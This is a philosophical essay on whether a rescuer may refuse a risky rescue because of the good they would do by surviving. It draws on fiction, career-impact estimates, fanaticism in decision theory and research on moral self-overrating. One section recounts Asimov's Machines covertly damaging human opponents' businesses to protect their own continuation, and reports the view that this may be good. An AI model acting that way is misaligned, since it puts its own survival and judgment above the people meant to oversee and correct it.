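
The Doctor, the hero of the BBC series *Doctor Who*, is a time traveller who has saved the Earth many times. In "The End of Time" (2009–10), written by Russell T Davies, he has just survived a battle he expected to kill him when he hears his elderly friend Wilfred Mott knocking on the glass of a sealed booth. Wilf had stepped in to let out a technician trapped in the booth beside it. Wilf's booth is about to fill with radiation, and the Doctor can free him only by entering the other booth and taking a fatal dose himself.

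Wilf tells the Doctor to leave him, because he is an old man and has had his time. The Doctor furiously agrees, saying that Wilf is "not remotely important" while he himself "could do so much more". He shouts that it isn't fair, but then goes into the booth.

The Doctor protests with the same argument as the surgeon, but his case for leaving is stronger than hers. Even a cautious estimate of his V would be in the millions, the dose is certain to be fatal, and the man he would be abandoning has asked him to go, which the stranger in the river has not asked of the surgeon.

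But the Doctor can regenerate. When he is dying, his body can renew itself with a different face and a changed personality. After the radiation forces him to regenerate, a new Doctor carries on saving planets, so most of the good he would have done still gets done. Earlier in the story, he told Wilf that regeneration still feels like dying, because everything he is dies and a new man walks away. If he is right, he loses what his life is worth to him, while other people keep nearly all of its instrumental value. His complaint that *he* could do so much more is then mainly about his own life. A prerogative might let him refuse for his own sake, but future benefit gives him much less of an excuse.

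He also told Wilf that if he is killed before he has time to regenerate, he stays dead. Suppose the probability of this is q, and his V is a million. If regeneration isn't a death, he should free Wilf as long as q is below about one in a million. If it is a death, freeing Wilf saves one life and loses an expected 1 + 1,000,000q, so the gain and loss are equal when q is zero, and the loss grows as q rises. Someone who holds the future-benefit view can therefore approve of the rescue only if regeneration is almost certain to work.

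### Luke goes, Harry waits

In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980), Luke Skywalker is training with Yoda, an ancient Jedi master, when he has a vision of his friends Han and Leia in pain and wants to leave at once. Yoda warns him that going might help them but would destroy everything they have fought for. The ghost of Luke's first teacher, Obi-Wan, adds that the Emperor is making Han and Leia suffer because he wants Luke.

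Yoda and Obi-Wan fear that the Emperor will turn the half-trained Luke to his side, as he turned another gifted pupil, Darth Vader. They consider this worse than Luke's death. The break-even formula omits this risk because it treats the end of the rescuer's good work as the worst result of a failed rescue. If Luke would save a thousand people as a Jedi but kill a thousand as the Emperor's servant, his turning would mean two thousand more deaths than if he remained a Jedi. That is twice the loss from his death, so he could justify only about half as much risk of turning as of dying.

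After Luke leaves, Obi-Wan calls him their last hope, and Yoda replies that there is another. The next film reveals that the other is Leia. If she could do Luke's work, he is more replaceable than Obi-Wan thinks, but she is also one of the friends he has gone to save. If Luke had known this, he could have argued that going would protect the rebellion's future.

The film does not clearly prove either of them right. Luke loses a hand and fails to save Han, and Leia has to turn her ship around to rescue Luke. But R2-D2, the droid Luke brought with him, repairs the ship just in time for them all to escape. Luke also refuses to join Vader.

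In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Harry hopes to end death for everyone. In chapter 85, a phoenix comes to carry him to Azkaban, a prison where creatures called Dementors slowly destroy the inmates. Harry knows how to kill Dementors, but the attempt could kill him. He decides to do it later, and the phoenix leaves and will not come back.

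Harry is refusing to risk his life for a whole prison, so his case is harder to defend than the surgeon's if only the number of people in immediate danger matters. It is easier to defend in other ways, because many of the prisoners will probably still be alive when he is ready, whereas the man in the river will drown within minutes, and Harry may be much more likely to succeed if he waits. But waiting does not help the prisoners who die in the meantime, and a person who puts off a dangerous rescue once can easily put it off again.

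Readers disagreed about whether Harry had failed a test of courage or turned down a bad gamble. A reader can think he chose correctly and still be sorry that the phoenix left.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's robots obey three laws. They may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They must obey people unless that would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. An ordinary robot on the riverbank would have to go in after the stranger even if the water was sure to destroy it.

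In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), great computers called the Machines run the world's economy under the same laws. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries about some small failures because the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine is producing less than it should.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, concludes that the Machines caused the failures on purpose. The managers who lost their posts or businesses had links to a movement that wants to get rid of the Machines. Calvin thinks the Machines now apply the first law to humanity as a whole. They have to preserve themselves first because humanity would suffer without them. An ordinary robot puts its own survival last, although it is also trying to keep people from harm.

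This is self-weighting, but the Machines do more than stay on the bank. They act against particular people to remove a threat to themselves, which is closer to pushing the stranger than to leaving him. It seems less shocking because they do little damage. Calvin says they will harm individuals only as much as they must, and one man who loses his factory finds other work.

Asimov never makes the Machines choose between their survival and somebody's life. Calvin's version of the first law would let them kill an opponent to survive, unless they also had a constraint against killing. Byerley finds her conclusion horrible, but she thinks it may be wonderful, because the Machines have ended war and famine. Readers who agree with her rely on Asimov's assurance that the Machines know what is good for humanity.

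### What Superman risks

Most superheroes never face the Doctor's choice because very little can hurt them. Yudkowsky discussed this in *Superhero Bias* (2007). He imagined a bulletproof hero, strong enough to throw cars, who breaks into a school to save 200 children from a gunman. In another world, a New York police officer with no powers breaks down a door to save three prostitutes. He asked which of them is the greater hero, and which is more likely to get a comic book.

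He answered that the officer shows far more virtue. He attributed the superhero's greater fame to the halo effect, people's tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. Strength and invulnerability are good qualities, so we credit the superhero with courage he has had no chance to show.

Someone who knowingly accepts a risk r of dying to save n people values her own survival at no more than n ÷ r of their lives. If the officer has a one-in-ten chance of being killed, he values his life at no more than 30 of theirs. If the superhero's chance is one in a million, his rescue shows only that he values his life at no more than 200 million others. He may be as selfless as the officer, but the rescue isn't good evidence of it, because a superhero who thought himself far more important than other people would have saved the children too.

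Yudkowsky distinguished what a rescue shows about someone from how much good it does. He thought a person who could save either the 200 children or the three adults should save the children, and that anyone who chose the adults to look braver would be guilty of something like manslaughter. He added that people who really want to save lives keep looking for safer ways to save more of them, and so have fewer chances to show courage.

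He also applied the idea to Gandhi, whose fame gave him some protection that the unknown people marching beside him lacked. But being important can also raise a person's risk. One commenter objected that Gandhi was assassinated, and another that the police are more likely to arrest the leader of a large protest than any one person in the crowd.

Superman's ordinary rescues are consistent with the future-benefit view. If he expects to save a million people and has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying when he pulls one man from a river, he should obviously rescue the man. To test the view, a writer has to add kryptonite, the mineral that can kill him.

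In the film *Batman v Superman* (2016), Batman argues that if there is even a 1% chance that Superman is humanity's enemy, people must treat it as a certainty and destroy him. In a post for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan, who rejects utilitarianism, argued that Batman's reasoning fails even by utilitarian standards. Killing him to remove a 1% chance of 7 billion deaths seems to save about 70 million lives on average, but Superman might also save the world one day, and if the chance of that is 1.1%, he is worth more alive. Caplan's main objection was that the most likely reason for Superman to attack humanity would be that humanity had attacked him first. One commenter replied that Superman might also attack because he had developed dementia.

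Caplan's numbers for deciding whether Batman should spare Superman also bear on what Superman may risk. On those numbers, Superman would save 77 million lives on average and destroy 70 million, so his V is 7 million. He should then refuse to enter a room full of kryptonite to save one person if the chance that it kills him is above about one in 7 million. If we lower his chance of saving the world from 1.1% to 0.9%, his V becomes minus 7 million. His death would then be a gain on average, and he should attempt any dangerous rescue he can find. The advice reverses even though nobody could tell those two chances apart.

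In *hpmor*, the villain Voldemort uses Batman's argument against Harry, because he believes a prophecy makes Harry a danger to the world. He tells Harry that sensible people whom others call good would agree that Harry must not leave alive, and urges him to die as a good person should. Great power to help usually comes with great power to harm, so a hero who points to all the lives that depend on him also gives his enemies a reason to fear him.

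### Changing one thing at a time

Audiences might admire a hero who saves one person because he gives up little to do it, because they know the plot will keep him alive, or because the rescue shows that they can trust his character. Changing the stories slightly helps to separate these explanations.

Most people would surely admire Superman more for a rescue if there were kryptonite in the room, so low risk doesn't seem to be what they admire. Low risk does explain why nobody thinks him reckless for rescuing a man from a river on an ordinary day. With kryptonite in the room, people might also worry about everyone else who needs him.

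The size of the real danger doesn't fully explain admiration either. In *Captain America: The First Avenger* (2011), an officer throws a grenade among recruits. The others run, but Steve Rogers, the weakest of them, throws himself on it. The grenade is a dummy, so Rogers was in no danger and saved nobody. The audience still admires him because he believed he was about to die for the others.

A commenter on *Superhero Bias* described something similar from real life. He took a friend through a cave that he knew well. He wasn't frightened, but she shook and cried in the tight places and insisted on going on. When she asked how he could be so brave, he told her that she was the brave one. They had been through the same cave, but only she had to overcome fear to do it.

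This may be why the Doctor's outburst doesn't spoil his rescue. Many viewers find the scene moving, and some may admire him more because he so badly wanted to live, though Williams would presumably say that a man who shouts about his own importance while his friend is trapped has had "one thought too many". People seem able to forgive a hero for calculating what his life is worth if he still attempts the rescue, but it is much less clear that they would forgive him for leaving his friend trapped because of that calculation.

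Plot protection is harder to test, because audiences nearly always have some idea of what will happen. When "The End of Time" was first broadcast, viewers already knew that a new actor would take over the part, so they could expect the planets to have a protector after this Doctor was gone. Suppose the BBC had cancelled the series, the Doctor had died for good, and the last scene had shown the Earth burning because nobody came to save it. Viewers might still have thought him noble, but far more of them would have thought him wrong. Plot protection therefore seems to explain why audiences don't worry about the people a hero might have saved later, rather than why they admire him.

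We can test whether character matters by changing the motive while keeping the danger and the result the same. Suppose the Doctor frees Wilf only because he wants people to remember him as a hero. Wilf would still be safe and the Doctor would still be irradiated, but we would admire him much less. Yudkowsky made the same point when he wrote that someone who risks his life to be virtuous shows far less virtue than someone who does it to save others.

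In the *Doctor Who* story "The Waters of Mars" (2009), which comes just before "The End of Time", the Doctor rescues the astronaut Adelaide Brooke from a death that is a fixed part of history. He boasts that he has saved "little people" before, but never anyone as important as her. She asks whether he is the one who decides that the others are unimportant. He has done more good than usual, since he has saved three people he would normally have left to die, but he has become frightening. Viewers who remember that scene have a reason to be relieved when he calls Wilf unimportant in "The End of Time" and then saves him.

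So character explains more of the admiration than low risk or a protective plot does. But Michael Vassar, commenting on *Superhero Bias*, had a less flattering explanation. He thought we would have evolved to like people for their value as allies rather than for their altruism, and that Superman would make a very valuable ally. Yudkowsky told him and two other critics that they were right. Vassar's suggestion explains well why comic books are written about Superman rather than the police officer, but it explains Rogers less easily, since at the time he is too weak to be much use as an ally.

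The next person trapped in Wilf's booth would want the Doctor to risk himself to save them, while the people who will need him next year would want him to stay alive. The stranger and the surgeon's patients have the same conflict. Stories rarely make the audience feel it, because the hero who cares about one old man nearly always saves the planet as well.

### Who decides whether the rescue works

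Fiction is reasonable evidence of what people admire, though writers also choose scenes because they are exciting, which favors a surgeon who attempts a rescue over one who stays on the bank. It is very poor evidence of how often dangerous rescues turn out well, because the author decides the outcome.

Yudkowsky made this unusually obvious in *hpmor*. By chapter 113, Harry is naked in a graveyard with only his wand, facing Voldemort and 36 armed followers. Yudkowsky stopped the story there and gave his readers 60 hours to work out how Harry could avoid immediate death. If nobody found a workable answer, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending". Many readers sent in solutions, and Harry lived. He would have been the same boy with the same plans in the sadder ending, so his survival isn't evidence about whether people like him should take such risks. The phoenix's departure doesn't show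 that waiting was a mistake, either. Yudkowsky added the phoenix when he revised chapter 85, after readers had begun to discuss the chapter.

Long-running series are especially misleading about danger. A real rescuer who took a 1% risk of dying a hundred times would have about a 37% chance of surviving them all, but the hero of a series usually has to survive every time because the series can't easily continue without him.

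Writers also like to let the hero avoid the choice. In *Spider-Man* (2002), the Green Goblin makes Spider-Man choose between the woman he loves and a cable car full of children, and he saves them all. A commenter on *Superhero Bias* thought that real people should be slow to assume that they can't save everyone. Another replied that anyone who gives to one life-saving charity instead of another is already choosing to save some people and not others. The surgeon should look for a rope, but a story in which she always finds one doesn't show what she should do when there isn't one.

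A writer chooses whom the audience gets to know. After Harry kills Voldemort's followers, he bandages the wounded Voldemort and feels like Batman fussing over the Joker while ignoring the Joker's victims. He thinks that caring more about the chief villain's fate than his followers' is a flaw in human nature. Rescue stories can exploit the same flaw. Viewers had known Wilf for two years by the time he knocked on the glass, but they knew nothing about the people the Doctor might save later. If Davies had spent that episode with a family on a planet that only this Doctor could save, many viewers would probably have wanted him to do as Wilf asked and leave.

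## How to estimate the good a survivor would do

A scriptwriter can choose how large a hero's V is, but a real surgeon has to estimate hers. On the future-benefit view, what she should do often depends on that estimate. For example, if her risk of drowning is 1%, she should swim out to the man in the river when V is below 89, even if each of her patients counts for as much as he does.

### Who would do the work if she died

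Suppose other surgeons would save 95% of the surgeon's 1,000 patients if she died. V is then only 50, and the break-even risk is 0.9 ÷ 51, or about 1.8%. If her risk is 1%, she should go in, and this holds as long as others would save more than about 91% of her patients.

This correction matters to non-consequentialists too. MacAskill (2014), writing about careers, argued that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration.

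*Replaceability* (2012), a blog post, imagines a surgeon who retires at 47 with about 2,000 life-saving operations still to do. Other surgeons save those patients, so her V depends on how much better her results would have been than her successor's. At a 1% risk, she should stay ashore if she would save 4.5% more people than her successor (a V of 90), but swim if she would save 4% more (a V of 80). A difference that small would be very hard to measure, especially before the hospital has hired the successor. She might also be the worse surgeon, in which case more people would live if she died.

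Those numbers are invented. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* tries to estimate real ones for Britain. Dividing the whole benefit of medicine by the number of doctors gives about 70 lives saved per career. But the author, who had given up clinical practice, says the loss from his leaving was smaller than that, because his colleagues took over the most important work he would have done and dropped the least important of their own. The patients who lose out when a doctor dies may therefore be people she would never have met, with much less urgent problems than her own patients.

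To estimate this smaller loss, he compared countries with different numbers of doctors. Britain has about 300 per 100,000 people, and on his curve one more doctor would save about five years of healthy life annually. Over forty years that comes to 200 years, or roughly seven lives. Countries with more doctors also tend to be richer, and when he adjusted for wealth, education and similar influences, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. He then suggested dividing the estimate by at least two again, because nurses, laboratory staff and others also contribute.

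| Estimate for a British doctor | Lives saved in a career | Break-even risk at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of medicine's benefit | 70 | 1.3% |
| Effect of one additional doctor | 7 | 11% |
| Adjusted for wealth and other influences | 3.3 | 21% |
| Half the credit given to other staff | 1.7 | 33% |

On all four rows, a typical British doctor should accept a 1% risk. (His final estimate, one or two lives, also allows for a rejected applicant filling an unused place at medical school. That doesn't help the patients of a doctor who drowns after qualifying.) The result could differ in a country with very few doctors, because the curve is steep up to about 50 doctors per 100,000 people and nearly flat after that. It could also differ for an irreplaceable specialist, since these figures are averages for the whole profession.

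Some evidence suggests that employers find it harder to replace people than the flat part of the curve implies. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms in which nobody had. The remaining workers earned about 0.6% more the following year, and most of the gain went to people in the same occupation as the dead worker. If a firm could easily hire someone just as good, a death shouldn't change what it pays everyone else. The economists estimated from this pattern that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, and more where few people have the right skills. Surveys of employers usually give a much lower figure, about a month's pay.

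As a very rough guide, we could treat a year's salary as a year's work. A surgeon who would save 1,000 people herself over twenty-five years saves 40 a year, so if she died, between 26 and 111 fewer people would be saved. Her break-even risk would be between 3.3% and 0.8%, a range that includes a 1% risk. The firms had fewer than thirty employees and most of them presumably weren't saving lives, so we can't use this estimate to decide what she should do. But it suggests that whether she should take the risk could depend on how replaceable she is. 80,000 Hours recommends asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and a surgeon could ask her hospital a similar question long before she faces such a choice.

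Research is harder still to predict. A leading scientist may be easier to replace than the loss to her collaborators suggests. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang) found that when a leading scientist died, her collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the entire fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more, and other scientists were unusually likely to cite the outsiders' work heavily. An earlier version of the paper put the increase in outsiders' articles at 8.6% on average.

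Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars, not because the stars kept them out by controlling grants or journals. So an eminent researcher who asks which of her rivals would carry on her work may overlook the people who would do it best, since they might not enter the field until she is dead. This doesn't mean that her V is negative, because the number of articles doesn't measure lives saved, and the newcomers presumably stopped doing something else.

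Money is often the least replaceable thing a person gives. The doctor who estimated how many lives British doctors save thought that in his first year of work he had saved about a tenth of a life through medicine and 1.6 lives by giving roughly £5,000 to effective health charities. 80,000 Hours points out that when someone gives away 30% of her income, hardly anyone else would have given that money in her place. At the doctor's figure of $5,000 a life, someone who will donate $450,000 before she retires has a V of about 90 from her donations alone, which is just enough to justify staying out of the river. But she could also buy life insurance that pays the same charities if she dies. The charities would then get the money either way, so she would have to accept the risk after all.

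### When the future good is more rescues

A lifeguard can also expect to save many people, but she will do it through rescues like the one she faces now. Suppose she will have 1,000 more chances, each with the surgeon's odds. She might put her V at 900 and stay on the beach, but she would have almost the same reason to stay tomorrow. If she refused every time, she would never save anyone, so she would have no future benefit to protect.

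Her mistake is to count the later rescues as if she were sure to be alive for all of them. If she survives today and takes the next k chances, she saves s people on average in the first. She attempts the second only if she survived the first, so it adds s × (1 − r), and the third adds s × (1 − r)². The total is

V = s × (1 − (1 − r)^k) ÷ r.

She should go today if s is greater than r × (1 + V). Putting this V into that condition and simplifying gives

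(1 − r)^k > r ÷ s.

With a 1% risk and a 90% chance of success, r ÷ s is about 0.011, and the left side stays above that as long as k is 447 or less. So she should go today if she will have at most 447 more chances after this one, which means she should take each of her last 448 chances. If the risk were one in 10,000, she should take each of her last 91,000 or so, and few lifeguards will have close to that many.

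Her V cannot exceed s ÷ r, which here is 90, however long her career is, because a person who keeps taking a 1% risk of death will, on average, die on the hundredth attempt.

Under this rule, the lifeguard with 1,000 chances should still, strangely, let the first 552 people drown before she starts work. This happens because the formula treats her own life as safe if she stays on the beach today, although she would have only about a 1% chance of surviving all 448 later rescues. If we weight her life by that chance, the expected loss from today's rescue falls from r to r × (1 − r)^k. The condition then reduces to s > r, and she should take every chance from the first day.

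The stricter rule would keep her alive through the years in which she refused, but those years don't help the people she is there to rescue. Taking all 1,000 chances would save about 90 people on average, and waiting for the last 448 would save about 89. If she made the original mistake of counting every later rescue at full value, she would wait for the last 99 and save about 57.

All this assumes that the rescues are equally dangerous. If today's rescue carries a 5% risk, and she can expect a hundred later rescues at a risk of 0.1% each, her V is about 86 and her break-even risk is about 1%. She should stay out of the water today, but that doesn't mean she should refuse a safer rescue tomorrow.

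The surgeon's operations don't put her in danger, so her V doesn't shrink in the same way. She could refuse every river rescue and still save 1,000 patients. A doctor in a war zone falls between her and the lifeguard. If the doctor saves four people a month and has a 1% chance of being killed each month, her V can't be more than 400, even if she plans to stay for the rest of her life.

### A very small chance of saving a trillion people

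Now suppose an astronomer is standing on the bank. If she lives, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she will stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, allowing a trillion more people to be born and live good lives. If we count those lives as saved, her V is 1,000, the same as the surgeon's. At a 1% risk, she should therefore let the man drown, even though she will almost certainly never save anyone.

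The larger the future might be, the less risk the astronomer may take. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney quotes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that allows for at least a 1% chance of a future with 10^52 happy lives. If the astronomer's survival lowered the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point, her V would be 10^39 on those figures. She should then let a million strangers drown rather than take a risk of dying much smaller than the risk from crossing a road.

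In decision theory, *fanaticism* is the claim that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the first good for certain (Kosonen, *Expected Value Fanaticism*). It follows from maximising expected value if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

This conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid, although most people find it incredible. *Expected Utility Maximization*, by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, begins with a choice between saving one person for certain and tossing a coin that saves five people if it lands heads. Many of us would toss the coin. If it landed heads, many of us would also risk those five lives on a second toss to save fifteen. Together, the two choices mean preferring a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen people to saving one for certain. Adding more such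 tosses can make the chance as small as we like. In an earlier essay, *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith concedes that this kind of argument leads to fanaticism if there is no limit on value.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian also imagine 1,000 people drowning. We can save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Everyone in the water would want us to take the chance, because it raises their own chance of living from 0.1% to 1%. Like the earlier agreement about the surgeon, this argument fails once everyone knows who the one person is. They reply that it shouldn't matter who gets saved, but a defender of equal weight might well say that it matters to the person left to drown.

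Kosonen gives another argument, about a distant planet that we can't affect. In a small version with made-up numbers, there is a 28% chance that nobody on the planet will survive a disaster, and a 24% chance each of one, two or three survivors. On Earth we can either save one person for certain or take a gamble that saves four people if the planet turns out to have no survivors, and nobody otherwise. The table shows how likely we are to reach each total across both planets.

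| Choice on Earth | At least 1 alive | At least 2 | At least 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one for certain | 100% | 72% | 48% | 24% |
| Gamble | 100% | 76% | 52% | 28% |

The gamble has at least as high a chance of reaching each total or more, and a higher chance for three of them, so by the principle of stochastic dominance it seems to be the better choice overall. But events on a planet we can't affect shouldn't change what we ought to do here, so the gamble must also be better if we consider only Earth. The same reasoning works for much smaller chances if the number of survivors on the planet could vary more widely. A chance of one in a billion, like the astronomer's, requires about a billion different possible totals.

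But these principles cause other problems. Kosonen describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of lives saved doubles with each toss. The average number is infinite, so a fanatic prefers playing the game to any result it could actually have. Suppose she holds a ticket for a slightly better version, which always saves one more life. Once she knows the result, she will pay $100 to swap her ticket for one to an ordinary game that has not yet been played. She foresees this, so she pays $50 beforehand to prevent the offer, even though she could keep her ticket for free by refusing the swap.

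It isn't clear how much this should worry the astronomer, because only a finite number of people could ever depend on her. Kosonen says it is debatable whether conclusions about infinite cases apply to finite ones, and considers the dispute over fanaticism unresolved.

### Ignoring tiny chances and avoiding risk

The simplest way to conclude that the astronomer should enter the water is to treat very small probabilities as zero. If she ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million, her V is zero and her break-even risk is 90%, the same as the retired clerk's. This doesn't change V for the surgeon or for the researcher with a one-in-ten chance of saving 10,000 people.

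However, almost any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. The surgeon will save a thousand people, but the chance that it will be any particular thousand is far below one in a million. If she ignored every future that improbable, she would have no lives left to count. So the surgeon has to group these futures together, and then the astronomer can ask why she can't group saving the world from her asteroid with every other way she might save it.

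Ignoring small chances can also go badly when many people do it. If a million astronomers each ignore a separate one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people, together they ignore about a one-in-a-thousand chance, which is worth a billion lives on average.

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to set an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The astronomer may still have to stay ashore if the limit is very high, but a low limit might make a disaster that kills a million people count as hardly worse than one that kills half as many. Kosonen warns that every alternative to fanaticism requires giving up some plausible principle.

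In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tries to separate ordinary choices from extreme ones without choosing a cut-off. He starts from our great uncertainty about how much good the world will contain whatever we do. Kosonen explains that with enough of this background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value is also at least as likely as the other to reach any given total, like the gamble in the table. This happens more easily when the probabilities are moderate than when most of the expected value comes from a tiny chance of something enormous. So the surgeon might have to go by expected value while the astronomer could ignore it. But in some cases Tarsney's principle would still require the fanatical choice.

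Risk aversion works differently, because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses a theory developed by Lara Buchak. In his example, a birdwatcher chooses between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, but choosing the first seems reasonable. In Buchak's theory, a person with some probability of winning a single prize adjusts that probability before multiplying it by the prize's value. Someone moderately averse to risk could, for example, raise the probability to the power of 1.5. An even chance of seeing 100 species would then be worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

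On the same scale, the researcher's one-in-ten chance of saving 10,000 people is worth saving about 316 for certain, not 1,000. The astronomer's one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion is worth about 0.03 of a life, so she should swim. But if humanity's future might contain 100,000 times as many people, the same chance would be worth more than 3,000 certain lives, and she should stay where she is. This kind of risk aversion still leads to fanaticism when the possible future is large enough, though it has to be much larger than it would without risk aversion.

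Risk aversion gives the surgeon a reason to stay ashore. If she is certain to save her patients and the man will drown without her, the worst outcome is possible only if she swims, because she and everyone who depends on her might die. With the same adjustment for risk aversion, she should refuse a 1% risk once V is above about 56. Without the adjustment, the threshold is 89.

Pettigrew also shows that risk aversion can lead to an alarming conclusion when the far future might be terrible. In his model, humanity has a one-in-100,000 chance of a very long, happy future and a one-in-10-million chance of an equally long future of misery. A donation that makes extinction less likely by one in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of very happy life on average, while saving a hundred young children for certain is worth only about 7,000 years of life. But at the level of risk aversion used above,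 the weight of the happy future falls to about three in 100 million and the weight of the miserable one rises to 1.5 in 10 million. The misery then counts for more than the happiness, so the donor should prefer to make extinction more likely.

An astronomer who accepted all this would have to count her ability to stop an asteroid as a reason against staying alive. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the model's moral assumptions, but he doesn't say whether they would be right.

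### What the stranger's survival might lead to

Nobody knows how the astronomer's life will affect humanity's chances over the next million years. She might stop an asteroid, or she might block a younger rival with a better telescope, much as some of the eminent scientists seem to have discouraged outsiders. If we have no reason to think she is more likely to help than to harm, the two possibilities cancel out, so her V is zero and she should go in after the man.

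But the two chances have to match almost exactly. If her chance of preventing extinction exceeds her chance of causing it by just one in a billion, her V is 1,000 again. She might answer that with so little evidence there is no right number for either chance, and that she should go by what she can foresee. That seems sensible, but she must then also give up any claim to special protection based on the far future.

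A commenter on *On expected utility, part 2* argued that in an emergency, if you think you have a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, you could easily be wrong about the 1%, but if you are 99.9% sure you can save one person, you must have a very clear reason for thinking so. At the river, the astronomer can see the man and judge the current, while her one-in-a-billion estimate is little more than a guess. But the guess could be too low as well as too high, so this doesn't show that she should treat the chance as zero.

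The man in the river has a future too. He may have children, and one of his descendants might start a war or prevent one. For the surgeon, these effects make less difference than they seem to, because her patients are people much like him. Suppose that each person who survives leads, on average, to L further lives in the long run. Saving him is then worth 1 + L instead of 1, and losing the surgeon and her patients costs 1,001 × (1 + L). Both sides grow in the same proportion, so her break-even risk is still about 0.09%. (If L were below −1, saving anyone would do more harm than good, and she would have to give up surgery as well.)

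The astronomer's case depends on a difference between her and other people. Suppose the trillion future lives depend equally on each of the 8 billion people alive today, so that an ordinary person's survival adds an average of 125 of them. The man's life is then worth 126 lives, including his own, and hers is worth 1,126 because her chance with the asteroid adds another 1,000. The break-even risk is 0.9 × 126 ÷ 1,126, or about 10%, so she should swim if the risk is 1%.

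If an ordinary person does not improve humanity's chance of survival, the break-even risk goes back to 0.09% and she should stay on the bank. To choose between these answers, she would need to know whether saving an average stranger improves that chance by one in 8 billion.

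## Whether an agent can judge its own importance

The surgeon's V depends largely on her own view of her skill and character. So far we have assumed that she is reliably good. People who agree that a thousand patients would outweigh the man in the river can still tell her to swim, because they doubt she will save anything like a thousand.

Cicero warned that self-love could give a useful man a pretext for doing wrong. Psychologists have since measured how much people overrate themselves, but not when they are deciding whether to risk their lives for a stranger.

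### How people rate their own morality

For *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) recruited 308 people online and based their main results on 270 of them. Participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, of which ten were moral (such as "honest" and "disloyal"), ten concerned competence and drive, and ten concerned sociability. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated themselves about 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3.

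Some of a gap like that could be reasonable, because people know much more about themselves than about strangers, and a cautious person will rate strangers closer to the middle of the scale. But nearly everyone in the sample described themselves as honest and fair. A person's own self-description is therefore good evidence of how most other people would describe themselves, and she should rate the average person almost as highly as herself. Tappin and McKay calculated how large a gap caution could justify and treated the rest as irrational.

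| Kind of trait | Whole gap (d) | Irrational part (d) | People with an irrational gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 1.34 | 1.11 | 90% |
| Competence and drive | 1.14 | 0.79 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.62 | −0.02 | 50% |

The effect size d is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large. For sociability, caution explained the whole gap.

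The surgeon's V probably depends more on the second row than the first, since it comes from her knowledge and hard work. The first row matters for whether she will keep using her skill for her patients, and whether she is really staying ashore for their sake.

These results don't show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Tappin and McKay suggest that underrating strangers could even be useful, because trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than suspecting an honest one. Either mistake would lead the surgeon to overestimate how many lives depend on her, because she would expect to save too many patients or expect her colleagues to save too few of them without her.

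These figures show that feeling like a good person is weak evidence of being one. Tappin and McKay cite an earlier study in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people. But the figures shouldn't be used to correct V's estimate of her own importance. We can't work out from ratings on a seven-point scale whether she is wrong by a factor of two or twenty, and a surgeon with years of recorded results has better evidence about herself than most people have about their honesty.

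It is less clear whether an inflated self-image makes people behave worse. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reports one study that found no link between how morally superior people felt and how they behaved in experimental games about trust. In another, people who had come to feel superior by criticising someone else behaved better afterwards.

*Being good to look good* (Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, 2022) examines double standards, which are closer to the surgeon's situation. It used survey data from 34,323 people in many countries and experiments with 700 more. People who reported a strong moral character tended to judge others harshly while playing down their own misdeeds, especially if they cared a lot about their reputation. A surgeon like that might excuse herself from a rescue for reasons she would not accept from a colleague.

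Her good record might also make her feel entitled to refuse. Psychologists call this *moral licensing*, and the evidence for it is weaker than it once seemed. *Licensing via Credentials* reports that reviews of the research put the effect at 0.18 to 0.32 standard deviations. After corrections for journals' preference for positive results, one estimate was 0.18 and another was slightly below zero.

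### Yudkowsky's rule

Revolutionaries often believe they are morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then become corrupt themselves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggested that evolution may have produced this pattern. Our ancestors could have gained by sincerely believing they were seizing power for everyone's good and then using it for their own. They would have had no secret plan to discover by looking into their own minds.

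Yudkowsky thought a person might believe she is acting for the good of others while the act triggers tendencies that evolved to benefit her. He concluded that even a person who cares only about results should distrust her own reasons for breaking a moral rule for the greater good. If her mind is biased in this way, she will probably get better results by keeping the rule.

*Ethical Injunctions*, an entry in an online reference work, defines an ethical injunction as a rule against doing something "even when it's the right thing to do". For example, it says you shouldn't rob a bank even if you plan to give the money to a good cause. The idea is that a robber who has reasoned herself into the robbery also believes she is doing the right thing, so the definition is less contradictory than it sounds.

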